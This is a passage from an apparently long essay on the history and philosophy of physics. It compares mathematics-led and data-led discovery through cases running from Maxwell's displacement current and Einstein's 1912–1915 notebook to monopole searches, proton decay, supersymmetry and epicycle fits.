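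Siegel gives Maxwell's mechanical model more credit than anyone else does. He argues that Maxwell's immediate aim was to extend the vortex theory to electric charges at rest, and that the new term described a literal flow of idle wheels as the cells deformed. But all the main symbols in the papers had both a mechanical and an electrical meaning, so the altered law could remain usable without the model. According to *The Whittaker-Maxwell Scaffolding* (2026), Siegel also holds that Maxwell believed in the vortices, even after losing confidence in some of the details.

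Chalmers thinks the mechanical model contributed little. The essential idea was that an electric force displaces the electricity in each molecule of an insulator, so that one side becomes positive and the other negative. Maxwell took this from Faraday and Ottaviano Mossotti, and he described it as independent of any theory of the internal mechanism. Chalmers concludes that Maxwell put the idea into the model for electrical reasons and then recovered it from the model. In December 1861, before the second half of the work was in print, Maxwell told a friend that he wanted to express the known facts "without the aid of hypothesis".

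Chalmers also cites Maxwell's statement that he did not propose the model as existing in nature. The longer passage that Longair quotes shows that Maxwell was referring to the rolling contact between the wheels and the vortices, which he called awkward. He could have believed in the vortices without claiming that the wheels existed, so this remark does not count against Siegel.

The textbook argument appears only in Maxwell's later writings. In "A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field" (1865) he left out the cells and wheels, treated displacement as a general property of insulators, and added its rate of change to the ordinary current, so that every current flowed in a closed circuit. He then derived electromagnetic waves in about a page. In his *Treatise* of 1873 he wrote that the difficulty of reconciling the laws of electromagnetism with currents that do not close was "one reason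 among many" for accepting the displacement current. He admitted that there was very little direct experimental evidence for it. Heinrich Hertz provided that evidence in 1888 by producing radio waves.

Consistency may have mattered to Maxwell earlier than this. *Kirchhoff's Current Law with Displacement Current* (2022) points to an equation for the conservation of charge in his papers of 1861 and 1862, and Eisenberg (2026) reads Siegel as saying that the need for mathematical precision drove Maxwell even more than the vortices did. But Maxwell could have written down the equation without starting from it, and Bromberg and Siegel both find that his immediate purpose was different.

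Maxwell began with a physical interpretation of his new term, whereas Dirac found his equation before its interpretation. The part of Maxwell's interpretation that involved idle wheels was wrong. By 1865 his equations no longer depended on his mechanical model, and they implied waves that nobody had yet produced.

### Gravity from 1907 to 1912

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein tried to fit the branches of physics to the new theory. Only gravity would not fit. When he adapted Newton's law in the obvious way, a body's downward acceleration depended on its sideways speed and internal energy, so a hot brick and a cold one would fall differently. This contradicted the old observation that all bodies fall alike, and he gave up the attempt.

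Einstein's alternative was the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, the idea behind the physicist in the windowless box. Norton (2020) stresses in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that Einstein valued it as a tool. Nobody had a relativistic theory of gravity, but he could use special relativity to work out what happens in an accelerating laboratory. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, the same results hold for gravity. He concluded that gravity slows clocks and bends light. By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which the speed of light varies from place to place.

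Einstein had done this with the same fairly simple mathematics as in 1905, and he was scornful of people who relied on more. Early in 1912 Max Abraham published a theory that extended Newton's equations from the three dimensions of space by adding time as a fourth. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, quotes Einstein's letters about it. Einstein told his friend Michele Besso that the theory's beauty had "bluffed" him for a fortnight, but that Abraham had made it "out of nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty" and it was completely untenable. Abraham had to let the speed of light vary, and Einstein showed that special relativity's rules relating moving observers then failed, even over the smallest distances.

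### The notebook of 1912 and 1913

In August 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich and asked a former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. Grossmann showed him the mathematics of curved spaces, which Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed. Its basic object is the metric, a set of numbers at each point that turns differences in coordinates into distances. On a flat sheet with square grid lines, two points whose coordinates differ by x and y are separated by a distance s, where s² = x² + y². On a curved surface the terms need coefficients that change from place to place. The metric is the list of these coefficients, and in spacetime there are ten of them.

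Einstein wanted equations that keep their form in any coordinates, a property called general covariance, because he thought it would extend relativity from steady motion to all motion. (He was mistaken. Erich Kretschmann pointed out in 1917 that with enough ingenuity a theorist can write almost any theory that way.) The equation he was looking for had the form

(something built from the metric) = κ × (energy and momentum of matter),

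where κ is proportional to Newton's G. He looked for the left-hand side in two ways, which historians call the physical strategy and the mathematical strategy.

The physical strategy starts from two requirements: a theory of gravity must agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, and it must conserve energy and momentum. Einstein built an expression that met these requirements, using Maxwell's theory as a model, and then asked in which coordinates it held. The mathematical strategy starts from the curvature tensor, an array of numbers that Bernhard Riemann devised and that is zero only where space is flat. Adding up some of its entries gives a smaller array, the Ricci tensor, which has ten independent numbers, as the metric does. An equation based on the Ricci tensor can hold in all coordinates, but it must still be checked for agreement with Newton's theory and conservation of energy.

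Einstein expected both strategies to lead to the same equation, so that he could use each to check the other. This worked early in the notebook, where he derived the law for the energy and momentum of a fluid in a gravitational field by physical reasoning, confirmed that it was generally covariant, and wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the page.

Einstein could not reconcile the mathematics of the field equation with his physical requirements. On one page of his notebook, under Grossmann's name, he wrote out the Ricci tensor, split it in two and labelled the second part "probable gravitation tensor". He would publish this expression on 4 November 1915. According to *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts*, the notebook also contains the final equations, in an approximate form for weak gravity. When he wrote the notebook, he rejected all of these candidates on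 physical grounds.

Einstein's notebook gives equations with almost no explanation, so historians can only make educated guesses about his reasons, as *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) notes. To compare a generally covariant equation with Newton's, you have to choose convenient coordinates. A physicist today can choose different ones for each calculation. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, argue that Einstein made the choice a permanent part of the theory. The same coordinates then had to give Newton's law, be compatible with energy conservation and allow for a rotating observer, and he could find none that did all three. Norton thinks Einstein understood coordinates in the modern way and made a different mistake. Norton, Janssen and Renn agree that Einstein also wrongly assumed that space must stay flat when gravity is weak.

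### The theory of 1913

Einstein could not satisfy both sets of demands, so he chose the equations from the physical strategy. He and Grossmann published them in 1913 in a paper known by the first word of its title, *Entwurf* ("outline"). The paper had nearly everything in the final theory except the correct field equations. Its equations held only in a limited set of coordinates. Einstein called this restriction the theory's "ugly dark spot" in a letter quoted in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011).

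The theory had worse problems. Einstein and Besso used it to calculate the unexplained part of the motion of Mercury's orbit and got 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43, according to BioEd Online's *Einstein was no lone genius*. Norton shows that it also contradicted the principle Einstein had started from, because under its equations the effect of uniform acceleration did not count as a gravitational field.

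Einstein kept the *Entwurf* theory for more than two years and found arguments in its favor. In August 1913 he devised an argument that generally covariant equations could not work, because they would leave the metric undetermined in any region empty of matter. In March 1914 he told Besso that the mathematics of covariance had been "only an impediment". That autumn he claimed to have proved that his requirements led to the *Entwurf* equations and no others.

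In September 1915 Einstein found that his equations failed for a rotating observer. In October he found that his proof of them did not work, because many other equations also met the condition that he thought singled out his own.

### Four papers in four weeks

Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper on each of four successive Thursdays in November 1915.

| Date | Left-hand side or result | What it achieved |
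|---|---|---|
| 4 November | The part of the Ricci tensor he had marked in the notebook | Equations that hold in a wide class of coordinates |
| 11 November | The whole Ricci tensor | Equations that hold in all coordinates, if all matter is made of electromagnetic and gravitational fields |
| 18 November | Mercury's orbit | 43 arcseconds a century |
| 25 November | The Ricci tensor again, with an extra term for matter on the right | The final equations, for any kind of matter |

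The calculation for Mercury contains no free parameter. In each orbit the closest point to the Sun should advance, beyond the pull of the other planets, by

24π³a²/[T²c²(1 − e²)] radians,

where a is the average distance from the Sun, T the period, e the eccentricity and c the speed of light. For Mercury a is 57.9 million kilometres, T is 88.0 days and e is 0.206. This gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century bring it to 43. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula long before, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. He was beside himself with excitement for days. The result could not help him choose between his second and fourth papers, though, because their equations agree in the empty space around the Sun.

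The last step shows how physics and mathematics shared the work. Suppose the left-hand side comes from curvature and is as simple as Einstein required. It must then be

R_ik + b·g_ik·R,

where R_ik is the Ricci tensor, g_ik is the metric, R is a single number calculated from both, and b is a number still to be found. General covariance allows any b. Norton points out that the conservation of energy and momentum requires b = −½, which gives Einstein's final equations in their modern form. (Conservation also allows a constant multiple of the metric, the cosmological constant Λ, and only measurement can say how large it is.)

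### Which strategy succeeded?

Everyone who studies the notebook agrees that Einstein tried the mathematical strategy first and then changed to the physical one, but they disagree about October 1915. In his 2000 paper, Norton accepts Einstein's own account. Einstein wrote in his first November paper that he had lost all trust in his old equations and had gone back to requiring a broader covariance. On 18 November he told David Hilbert, a mathematician in Göttingen seeking the same equations, that he and Grossmann had considered the right ones three years earlier. The difficulty, he said, had been to recognise that they generalised Newton's law. In December he told Besso that this time "the most obvious was correct", 21 months after telling him that the same mathematics had been an impediment.

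Janssen and Renn think that Einstein came back by the physical route and later misremembered it. By 1914 he had a method that produced both the field equations and the conservation of energy from a single expression, the Lagrangian. For the *Entwurf* theory this was roughly the square of the gravitational field, as in Maxwell's theory, and he defined the field as the rate at which the metric changes from place to place. When his proof of uniqueness failed, he was free to change a part. If the field is instead defined as a particular sum of three such rates, called the Christoffel symbols, and nothing else is changed, the method yields the equations of 4 November. Einstein called the old definition "a fateful prejudice" and told his colleague Arnold Sommerfeld that the new one was the key to the solution.

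They describe their case as strong but largely circumstantial, and in Physics Today (2015) they accept that no conclusive evidence shows which step came first. To explain the letters, they suggest that Einstein had two routes to the same equations and presented the simpler and more persuasive one, since he could hardly win over sceptics with the method that had just failed him. They say he then developed "selective amnesia". A reviewer of their later book in Mathematical Reviews (2023) disagreed, writing that Einstein found the equations by discovering general covariance.

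By 2020 Norton had moved part of the way towards them. He still sees no reason to doubt that Einstein was thinking mainly about covariance, but he thinks Einstein could return to it only because he now had a method that kept energy and momentum conserved. This seems the best reading, because letters written within weeks of the events are good evidence of what Einstein thought had happened but weaker evidence of the order of his steps. On either account, the mathematical strategy produced the right equations in 1912 but gave Einstein no way to recognise them. The physical strategy produced the wrong equations in 1913 and then the means of checking the right ones.

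Hilbert's attempt supports the same conclusion. He took a mathematical approach and chose the right Lagrangian, Riemann's curvature in its simplest form. But the printer's proofs of his paper, which came to light in the 1990s, show that he had also accepted Einstein's argument against general covariance. He had restricted the coordinates, so his equations at that stage were not generally covariant either.

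### The lecture of 1933

Einstein began his Oxford lecture of 10 June 1933 by advising the audience to ignore what theoretical physicists say about their methods and look at what they do. He then said that nature is "the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". Experience might suggest concepts and remained the only test of their usefulness, he said, but "the creative principle resides in mathematics". He supported this with two examples. Starting from a four-dimensional space with a metric and looking for the simplest laws the metric can satisfy leads to general relativity in empty space. Adding one more field of a suitable kind and looking for the simplest laws it can satisfy leads to Maxwell's equations in empty space.

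The recipe yields both theories, but neither was found that way. Maxwell had no four-dimensional space to start from. Physicists got that idea from special relativity, which Einstein had found by studying Maxwell's equations. Einstein had the Ricci tensor in his notebook but took about three years to see that it was what he wanted. He advised judging physicists by their deeds, and by that standard the notebook is better evidence than the lecture of how he found his theory.

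Norton nevertheless regards the lecture as a sincere lesson from experience. Einstein believed that neglecting mathematical simplicity had delayed him by three years and nearly made him lose priority to Hilbert. Janssen and Renn add that the story helped justify the purely mathematical search for a unified field theory that occupied his later career. The two explanations are compatible, and both help explain why he recommended in the lecture something close to what he had criticized Abraham for in 1912.

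### Did any data call for the theory?

Penrose saw no observational need for general relativity, and Zahavy adds that a machine trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to learn from. The one known error, in Mercury's orbit, did not start Einstein's search, and he kept the *Entwurf* theory even though it accounted for less than half of that error. No rival did better at the time. Besso later calculated that Gunnar Nordström's competing theory gave 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction. Mercury's orbit therefore served as a test at the end, and it was a good test because Einstein had not used the size of the error to build his equations.

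Measurements helped to suggest the form of Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's pendulums and then Eötvös's experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. This equality ruled out the simplest relativistic theory of gravity in 1907 and gave Einstein the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. It was not an anomaly, so a machine looking for errors in Newton's theory would have passed over it.

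The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity also had a basis in observation. Norton describes special relativity as hidden in nineteenth-century results on electricity and magnetism until Einstein worked out how to extract it.

Penrose is therefore right that no measurement forced the new theory on physicists in 1915, when they could still blame Mercury's motion on unseen matter. General relativity also counts as mathematics-first because the form of its field equations came from Riemann's geometry. But Einstein did rely on data, since his reason for using geometry at all was the observed fact that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. He wrote to the physicist Max von Laue in 1950 that without the equivalence principle one cannot see why curvature "should have anything at all to do with gravitation".

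## How often does the mathematics-first way fail?

Physicists tell the stories of the positron, the omega-minus and general relativity because those extensions of the mathematics worked. Few people write the history of an extension that led nowhere, and a list of successes can't show the success rate. Ten successes could come from fifteen attempts, which would make starting from the mathematics a superb method, or from a thousand, which would make it close to a lottery. Shalyt and colleagues draw refuted theories as stumps on their tree, but the human discoveries in their table of examples all come from branches that survived.

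A fairer sample would include every serious attempt at one problem. Between 1912 and 1915, Max Abraham, Gustav Mie, Gunnar Nordström, and Einstein with Marcel Grossmann each published a relativistic theory of gravity that failed, and in November 1915 Einstein published the one that lasted. Even this rate of one success in five probably overstates how often the method succeeds, since historians know the problem so well because somebody solved it.

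### One paper, two predictions

Dirac's 1931 paper offers the closest comparison, because he used the same method twice in it. He discussed the anti-electron in part of the introduction, but his main subject was monopoles, which are isolated magnetic poles. Cutting a bar magnet in two produces two magnets, each with a north and a south pole, and nobody has ever isolated one pole. Dirac wanted to know why electric charge comes in whole multiples of a smallest unit, and he found that the existence of even one monopole would explain it.

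A simplified version of the argument starts from the phase of a particle's wave, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. When a particle of charge q goes round a closed loop in a magnetic field, its phase shifts by q/ħc times the magnetic flux through the loop, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Imagine a sphere around a pole of strength μ, so that the total flux out of the sphere is 4πμ. Start with a tiny loop at the top, let it widen as it slides to the equator, and let it shrink to a point at the bottom. The flux through the surface above the loop has grown from zero to 4πμ, and the phase shift has grown to 4πqμ/ħc. But a loop that has shrunk to a point can't produce any noticeable shift. The shift must therefore be a whole number n of complete turns:

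4πqμ/ħc = 2πn, so q = n × ħc/2μ.

If one such pole exists anywhere, every charge in the universe has to be a whole multiple of ħc/2μ.

The equation also implies that the weakest pole has a strength of 68.5e, where e is the electron's charge, because ħc is about 137e². Two opposite poles therefore attract each other about 4,700 times as strongly as an electron and a proton. Dirac thought this might be why nobody had separated them. He had hoped to derive the number 137 and found it "rather disappointing" to get only a link between electric and magnetic charge. But quantum mechanics allowed the poles without any change to its formalism, and he wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it".

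Arthur Eddington refereed Dirac's paper for the Royal Society. According to the archive's summary of *Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (1931), he recommended publishing it in full but thought the new part unlikely to lead anywhere. Dirac did not give up on the idea, and in *The Theory of Magnetic Poles* (1948) he wrote that nobody had yet proposed any other reason why charge comes in units. The argument still motivates searches for magnetic poles (Ellis, Mavromatos and colleagues, 2026, *MoEDAL-MAPP*).

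So far Eddington has been right about magnetic monopoles. The closest anyone has come to finding one was on 14 February 1982, when Blas Cabrera's superconducting loop at Stanford registered a jump in current of exactly the size that a Dirac monopole would cause. Cabrera's group built better detectors but never saw another such jump, and a mechanical disturbance could have caused the first (Mitsou 2026, *Magnetic monopoles*).

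At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the MoEDAL experiment surrounds a collision point with plastic sheets, in which a monopole would leave a trail of damage, and aluminium bars, which would trap it. The team has excluded monopoles with masses up to 4.2 TeV (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts, about a thousand times the mass of a proton), depending on their magnetic charge. Another LHC experiment, ATLAS, has excluded monopoles with smaller magnetic charges up to 3.7 TeV. These limits depend on calculations of how often collisions would produce monopoles, which are difficult because monopoles interact so strongly.

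Other experiments look for poles arriving from space. In the 1990s the MACRO detector, under a mountain in Italy, set an upper limit of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per square centimetre per second per steradian for very heavy poles, or about two a year through a football pitch. The NOvA detector in Minnesota is on the surface, so it can also detect lighter poles that rock would stop. *Ionization-based search for magnetic monopoles using the NOvA Far Detector* (2025) gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for heavy poles, in the same units. *Timing-Based Search for Magnetic Monopoles with the NOvA Detector on the Surface* (2026) gives a limit of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ for slow poles heavier than 10⁹ GeV.

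Dirac's two predictions differ partly in how much the mathematics determined. The anti-electron had to have the electron's mass, so experimenters could recognize it when they found it. Dirac's argument for monopoles gives their strength but not their mass, so searches can rule them out in one mass range after another without ever refuting the idea.

### Protons that do not decay

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, has 19 free parameters. The physicist John Ellis calls it "a mess" in Symmetry's *A GUT feeling about physics*. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow's *Unity of All Elementary-Particle Forces* (1974) proposed that the three forces are parts of a single force with the symmetry SU(5). SU(5) is the smallest single symmetry of the right kind that can contain all three.

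SU(5) mixes five basic objects. Nagata, Hebecker and Hisano (2025), in *Grand Unified Theories*, describe how the known particles fit. One family of five holds the electron, the neutrino and the anti-down quark, which comes in three varieties called colours. The charges in a complete family have to add up to zero. The electron has −1 and the neutrino 0, so each of the three anti-down quarks must have +1/3, which is what physicists observe. Grand unification thus explains the units of charge without assuming a monopole. (It predicts monopoles anyway, as Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov showed in 1974, but at masses of about 10¹⁵ GeV or more, far beyond any collider. The early universe should have made too many of them. Cosmic inflation, a brief and enormous early expansion, would have thinned them out, perhaps until there were none left to find.)

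The new symmetry also requires twelve new force-carrying particles, the X bosons, which can turn a quark into an electron or its antiparticle, the positron. A proton could then decay into a positron and a neutral pion. The proton's average lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the X boson's mass, so an X ten times as heavy makes protons last 10,000 times as long. Theorists estimated the X boson's mass from the energy at which the three forces should become equally strong.

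The simplest version of SU(5) predicted a proton lifetime of about 10³⁰ years, according to *Proton decay and grand unification* (2009). The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, but a thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons, so a tank of that size should have shown hundreds of decays a year. Physicists built such tanks underground to shield them from cosmic rays. In September 1983, Physics Today reported the result in *Proton decay not seen at predicted rate* (1983). The simplest theory failed even under a conservative calculation, which gives a lifetime of no more than 10³² years according to *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link*.

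The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the limit. In data from 1996 to 2018, *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020) found no decays into a positron and a pion and set a minimum lifetime of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. That is 24,000 times the early prediction and 240 times the highest prediction.

Simple SU(5) has other faults. It gives neutrinos no mass, and it gives the down quark the same mass as the electron. More precise measurements also showed that the three forces never reach a common strength if only the known particles exist. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (Senjanović and Zantedeschi, 2024) shows that extra terms can fix all of these faults at once, but only if the forces unify at around 10¹⁴ GeV, which leaves the proton barely stable enough to agree with experiment. Larger theories agree with experiment more easily, but without supersymmetry they allow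 such a wide range of unification energies that their predictions about the proton are much looser. The simplest theory had the merit that experiments could rule it out within a decade. Its successors are harder to rule out, and the planned Hyper-Kamiokande detector will only be able to test proton lifetimes up to about 10³⁵ years.

### Supersymmetry and the mass of the Higgs boson

Supersymmetry relates fermions, such as electrons and quarks, to bosons, such as the photon. Every known particle would have a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. Experimenters would have noticed partners with the same masses as the known particles, so the symmetry must be imperfect and the partners heavier. The symmetry itself does not determine how much heavier, as D'Onofrio and Moortgat (2025) point out in *Supersymmetry, Part II (Experiment)*. Physicists expected the LHC to find the partners because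 of a further argument, called naturalness.

In the Standard Model, the square of the Higgs boson's mass is a free parameter plus corrections from the particles that the Higgs interacts with. The corrections grow with the square of the highest energy at which the theory still holds. The measured mass is 125 GeV, so its square is about 15,600 GeV². If the Standard Model holds up to 10¹⁶ GeV, the corrections come to a few times 10³⁰ GeV². To cancel them, the free parameter has to match them in all but the last five of 31 digits, even though the two numbers are unrelated. The theory allows this, but it looks like a clue that something is missing.

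Fermions and bosons contribute corrections of opposite sign to the square of the Higgs mass, so in a supersymmetric theory each particle's partner cancels its contribution. Because the partners are heavier, the cancellation is incomplete, and the remainder grows with the square of the partner's mass. For the remainder to be about as small as the measured value, the important partners should weigh no more than about 1 TeV. The most important is the stop, the partner of the top quark, because the top quark interacts most strongly with the Higgs.

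This kind of reasoning had worked before. In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee noticed that a tiny measured difference between the masses of two kaons would need a delicate cancellation unless a fourth quark existed that was not much heavier than the proton. They estimated its mass at about 1.5 GeV, and experimenters found this fourth quark, the charm quark, that November.

Supersymmetry was also attractive because the lightest partner might be the dark matter, and because partners near 1 TeV make the strengths of the three forces equal at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV. Requiring them to be equal lets theorists calculate the strength of the strong force from the other two. Nagata and colleagues get 0.117 this way, and the measured value is 0.1180 ± 0.0009. They warn that the match is partly luck, because typical corrections move the calculated figure to 0.126.

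The LHC's physicists therefore had "high expectations for SUSY" when it started, according to *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), by one of the collider's two largest teams. No search has found a significant excess of events. In a 2025 review quoted by the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2025), Hyun Min Lee gives lower mass limits of about 2.4 TeV for the gluino (the gluon's partner), 1.8 TeV for the partners of the quarks in general, and 1.25 TeV for the stop (the top quark's partner). These limits are approximate because they assume simple patterns of decay. D'Onofrio and Moortgat caution that real supersymmetric particles could decay in more complicated ways and escape detection.

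The searches refute the expectation about the partner particles' masses, but not supersymmetry itself. The simplest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model has 105 new free parameters, so theorists can make the partners heavier. Partners at 10 TeV would still remove most of the coincidence in the Higgs mass, leaving a cancellation of perhaps one part in a thousand instead of one in 10²⁶. But the argument physicists used to decide where to look was wrong, or at best imprecise, and it gives no definite mass at which they should stop looking.

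### A theory that looked wrong for years

Yang–Mills theory is the best reason not to reject an extension too soon. You can shift the phase of a charged particle's wave by a different amount at every point, as long as the electromagnetic field changes to compensate. Dirac used this freedom in 1931 and credited the principle to Hermann Weyl. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills asked what would happen if physicists had the same freedom to mix protons and neutrons differently at every point. The mathematics then requires three new fields, which act on one another as well as on matter. It also seems to require that their particles, like the photon, have no mass.

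Some of these massless particles would carry electric charge, so they should have been easy to produce, but nobody had seen any. Massless particles also give forces a long range, while the nuclear force hardly reaches beyond the nucleus. Wolfgang Pauli had worked out much the same mathematics in 1953 and put it aside for this reason. When Yang gave a seminar in Princeton in February 1954, Pauli asked what the mass of the field was. Yang later recalled answering that the problem was complicated and they had no definite conclusion. Pauli replied that this was not a sufficient excuse, and Yang sat down until Robert Oppenheimer asked the audience to let him continue.

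Pauli's objection was sound, and answering it took about twenty years. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and independently Robert Brout and François Englert, showed that a field filling all of space can give the carriers mass while the equations keep their symmetry. A few years later, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam used this mechanism to combine the weak force with electromagnetism. In 1971 't Hooft showed that such theories give finite answers. The strong force needed a different solution. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer found that a Yang–Mills force can weaken at short distances. Its carriers, the gluons, are massless, but nobody sees them alone because they never escape from particles such as the proton.

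In 1983, experimenters found the W and Z bosons, the heavy carriers of the weak force, but failed to see protons decay. The Standard Model consists of Yang–Mills theory, the older theory of electromagnetism, the Higgs field and matter. But Yang and Mills had applied their theory to the wrong symmetry, the one between protons and neutrons, which turned out not to be the one that produces a force. A count made in 1960 would have listed their theory as a failure.

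Supporters of supersymmetry can reasonably cite this example, but it supports their case less than it first appears to. By the mid-1970s, theorists had used measurements of the weak force to predict roughly how heavy the W and Z were, and they were right. After about fifty years of work on supersymmetry, there is still no comparable prediction for the masses of its particles.

### Does beauty mislead?

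The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that beauty has led theorists astray. They learn what counts as beautiful from the theories that worked, so their taste is no guide to laws of a new kind. She especially criticizes naturalness, because calling the Higgs mass improbable requires knowing how likely each value of the free parameter was, and we can observe only one universe. She accepts that mathematics has led to discoveries, but thinks it did so when there was a genuine contradiction to resolve, such as the one between Newton's gravity and special relativity, and not just a number that looked odd.

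One reply is that theorists have little besides mathematics to work with. The energy at which the forces may unify is about a trillion times what the LHC reaches, so data can suggest the form of a theory there only through indirect effects such as proton decay. This explains why physicists rely on mathematics, but it does not make their guesses more likely to be right.

A better reply, which Hossenfelder largely accepts, is to distinguish mathematical consistency from taste. The LHC tested predictions based on each. Without a Higgs boson or something in its place, the Standard Model gives a probability of more than 100 per cent for some collisions between W bosons at energies of around 1 TeV. Physicists therefore knew that the LHC should find something in that range, and it found the Higgs in 2012. It has not found the partner particles that people expected because of naturalness, which is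 a criterion of taste. Dirac likewise relied on consistency to reach his equation, but on taste when he took holes for protons.

Yang–Mills theory does not fit this division neatly. No contradiction forced Yang and Mills to extend Weyl's principle. They thought a symmetry ought to hold separately at each point, which is closer to taste, and their theory at first contradicted observation. Consistency mattered later, when theorists needed a theory of the weak force that gave finite answers. Taste seems to help theorists find ideas to try without giving them much reason to believe those ideas.

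The data-first way also has uncounted failures. Vulcan is famous, but most failed fits are forgotten. Late in 2015 both large LHC experiments saw slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote several hundred papers to explain the excess, and some proposed that it came from a magnetic pole bound to its opposite. Mitsou notes that the excess did not hold up when the experiments analysed more data. Nobody has a full count of failures for either way, so there is little evidence that one succeeds more often than the other.

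### Why mathematics fits at all

In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why mathematics works so well in physics, and called this success a "wonderful gift which we neither understand nor deserve". Wigner wrote that Newton could check his law of gravity to only about 4 per cent, but that it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million. Similarly, physicists worked out the rules of quantum mechanics from simple cases such as hydrogen, and those rules later gave the lowest energy of helium to one part in ten million.

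Selection explains some of this, because mathematicians have produced far more structures than physicists use, and we notice the ones that fit. Another reason is that much mathematics grew out of physical problems. But selection does not explain Wigner's examples, because physicists accepted Newton's law before they could measure its full accuracy.

One explanation that does address them is the separation of scales. Physics at very short distances usually affects physics at longer distances only through a few numbers, such as masses and charges. Kenneth Wilson and others made this precise in the 1970s. If a particle of mass M is too heavy to produce at energy E, its remaining effects typically shrink as (E/M)². For example, Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay left out the W boson, which weighs about 80 GeV. At an energy of a thousandth of a GeV, the resulting error is only about one part in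 ten billion. A theorist can therefore write down the simplest equation that a symmetry allows and be nearly right, because most of the more complicated terms become negligible at low energy.

This explains why a simple law often remains accurate far beyond the measurements that first supported it, but not why nature has symmetries. It also limits what we can conclude from a success. For example, Fermi's theory would have fitted beta decay almost equally well if a quite different particle had existed in place of the W.

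The mass of the Higgs boson seems to be an exception to the separation of scales, because the corrections to it grow with the energy of whatever lies beyond the Standard Model. The energy density of empty space, which may be what cosmologists measure as dark energy, is a worse exception, because simple estimates exceed the measured value by dozens of powers of ten. Naturalness is in effect the expectation that the separation of scales holds for the Higgs mass too. Some theorists now doubt that it does, because the LHC has not found partner particles.

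## What can data not settle on their own?

Measurements of beta decay alone could not have identified the W boson, because several theories would have fitted them equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It affects both people and machines, and more data of the same kind often does not help.

### Circles upon circles

Greek astronomers built the path of a planet out of circles. The planet moves steadily round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves steadily round a large one, the deferent. An astronomer who wants more accuracy can put another small circle on top of the first. If the circles have radii R₀, R₁, R₂ and turn at rates ω₀, ω₁, ω₂, the planet's position at time t is

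x = R₀ cos ω₀t + R₁ cos ω₁t + R₂ cos ω₂t + …

y = R₀ sin ω₀t + R₁ sin ω₁t + R₂ sin ω₂t + …

Mathematicians call such a sum a Fourier series, and with enough terms it can match any continuous repeating path as closely as you like. In *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, Gallavotti (2008) shows that epicycles and Fourier series are equivalent even for motions such as the Moon's, which combine several cycles and never exactly repeat.

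Tycho's measurements could not have distinguished Kepler's ellipse for Mars from a suitable combination of circles. A single large circle, with its centre 13.9 per cent of its radius away from the Sun, puts Mars in the wrong direction by up to about 160 arcminutes, as seen from the Sun. Adding a small circle, 4.6 per cent of the size of the large one, that turns twice per orbit reduces the worst error to about eight arcminutes. Three more circles, of 0.32, 0.11 and 0.03 per cent, which turn three times forwards, once backwards and four times forwards per orbit respectively, reduce it to about a fifth of an arcminute, a tenth of the error in Tycho's measurements.

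A fit that good would be no evidence that Mars rides on circles. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) even derives such a sum from Newton's law, so the circles are compatible with the right cause as well as with wrong ones. Their sizes do hold a clue, though. The 0.32 per cent is one and a half times the square of 4.6 per cent, the 0.11 per cent is half that square, and nearly the same relations hold for the other planets. In a theory of circles these are coincidences. In an ellipse they have to occur, because one number, the eccentricity, fixes the size of every circle. (Neural networks that predict orbits well without containing Newton's law raise the same problem.)

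It is tempting to conclude that Ptolemy was doing Fourier analysis. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) calls this "Good math, bad history".

A different kind of measurement can separate theories that otherwise agree. Ptolemy's theory predicted the Moon's direction well, but it made the Moon's distance vary so much that its apparent size should have changed noticeably, and it doesn't. Copernicus used a second epicycle instead and predicted direction about as accurately, with a much smaller change in distance. An astronomer with only directions could not have chosen between the two theories, just as directions alone could not show that Kepler's first model of Mars was wrong.

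Computer searches for equations run into the same ambiguity. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a single hump of water that travels along a channel at speed c without changing shape. The hump satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a law of shallow-water waves in which taller humps travel faster. It also satisfies a much simpler equation in which every wave travels at speed c, whatever its height. Filming the same hump for longer can't show which equation is correct, but filming a hump of a different height would, because the two equations predict different speeds for it.

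The ambiguity is worse in cosmology. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett and Desmond (2022) generated 5.2 million formulas by computer and fit each to data on how fast the universe has expanded, taken from supernovae and old galaxies. About 40 of them described the data more economically than the Friedmann equation, which cosmologists derive from general relativity. Most cosmologists would still keep the Friedmann equation, for reasons that come from outside this data set.

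### Paying for parameters

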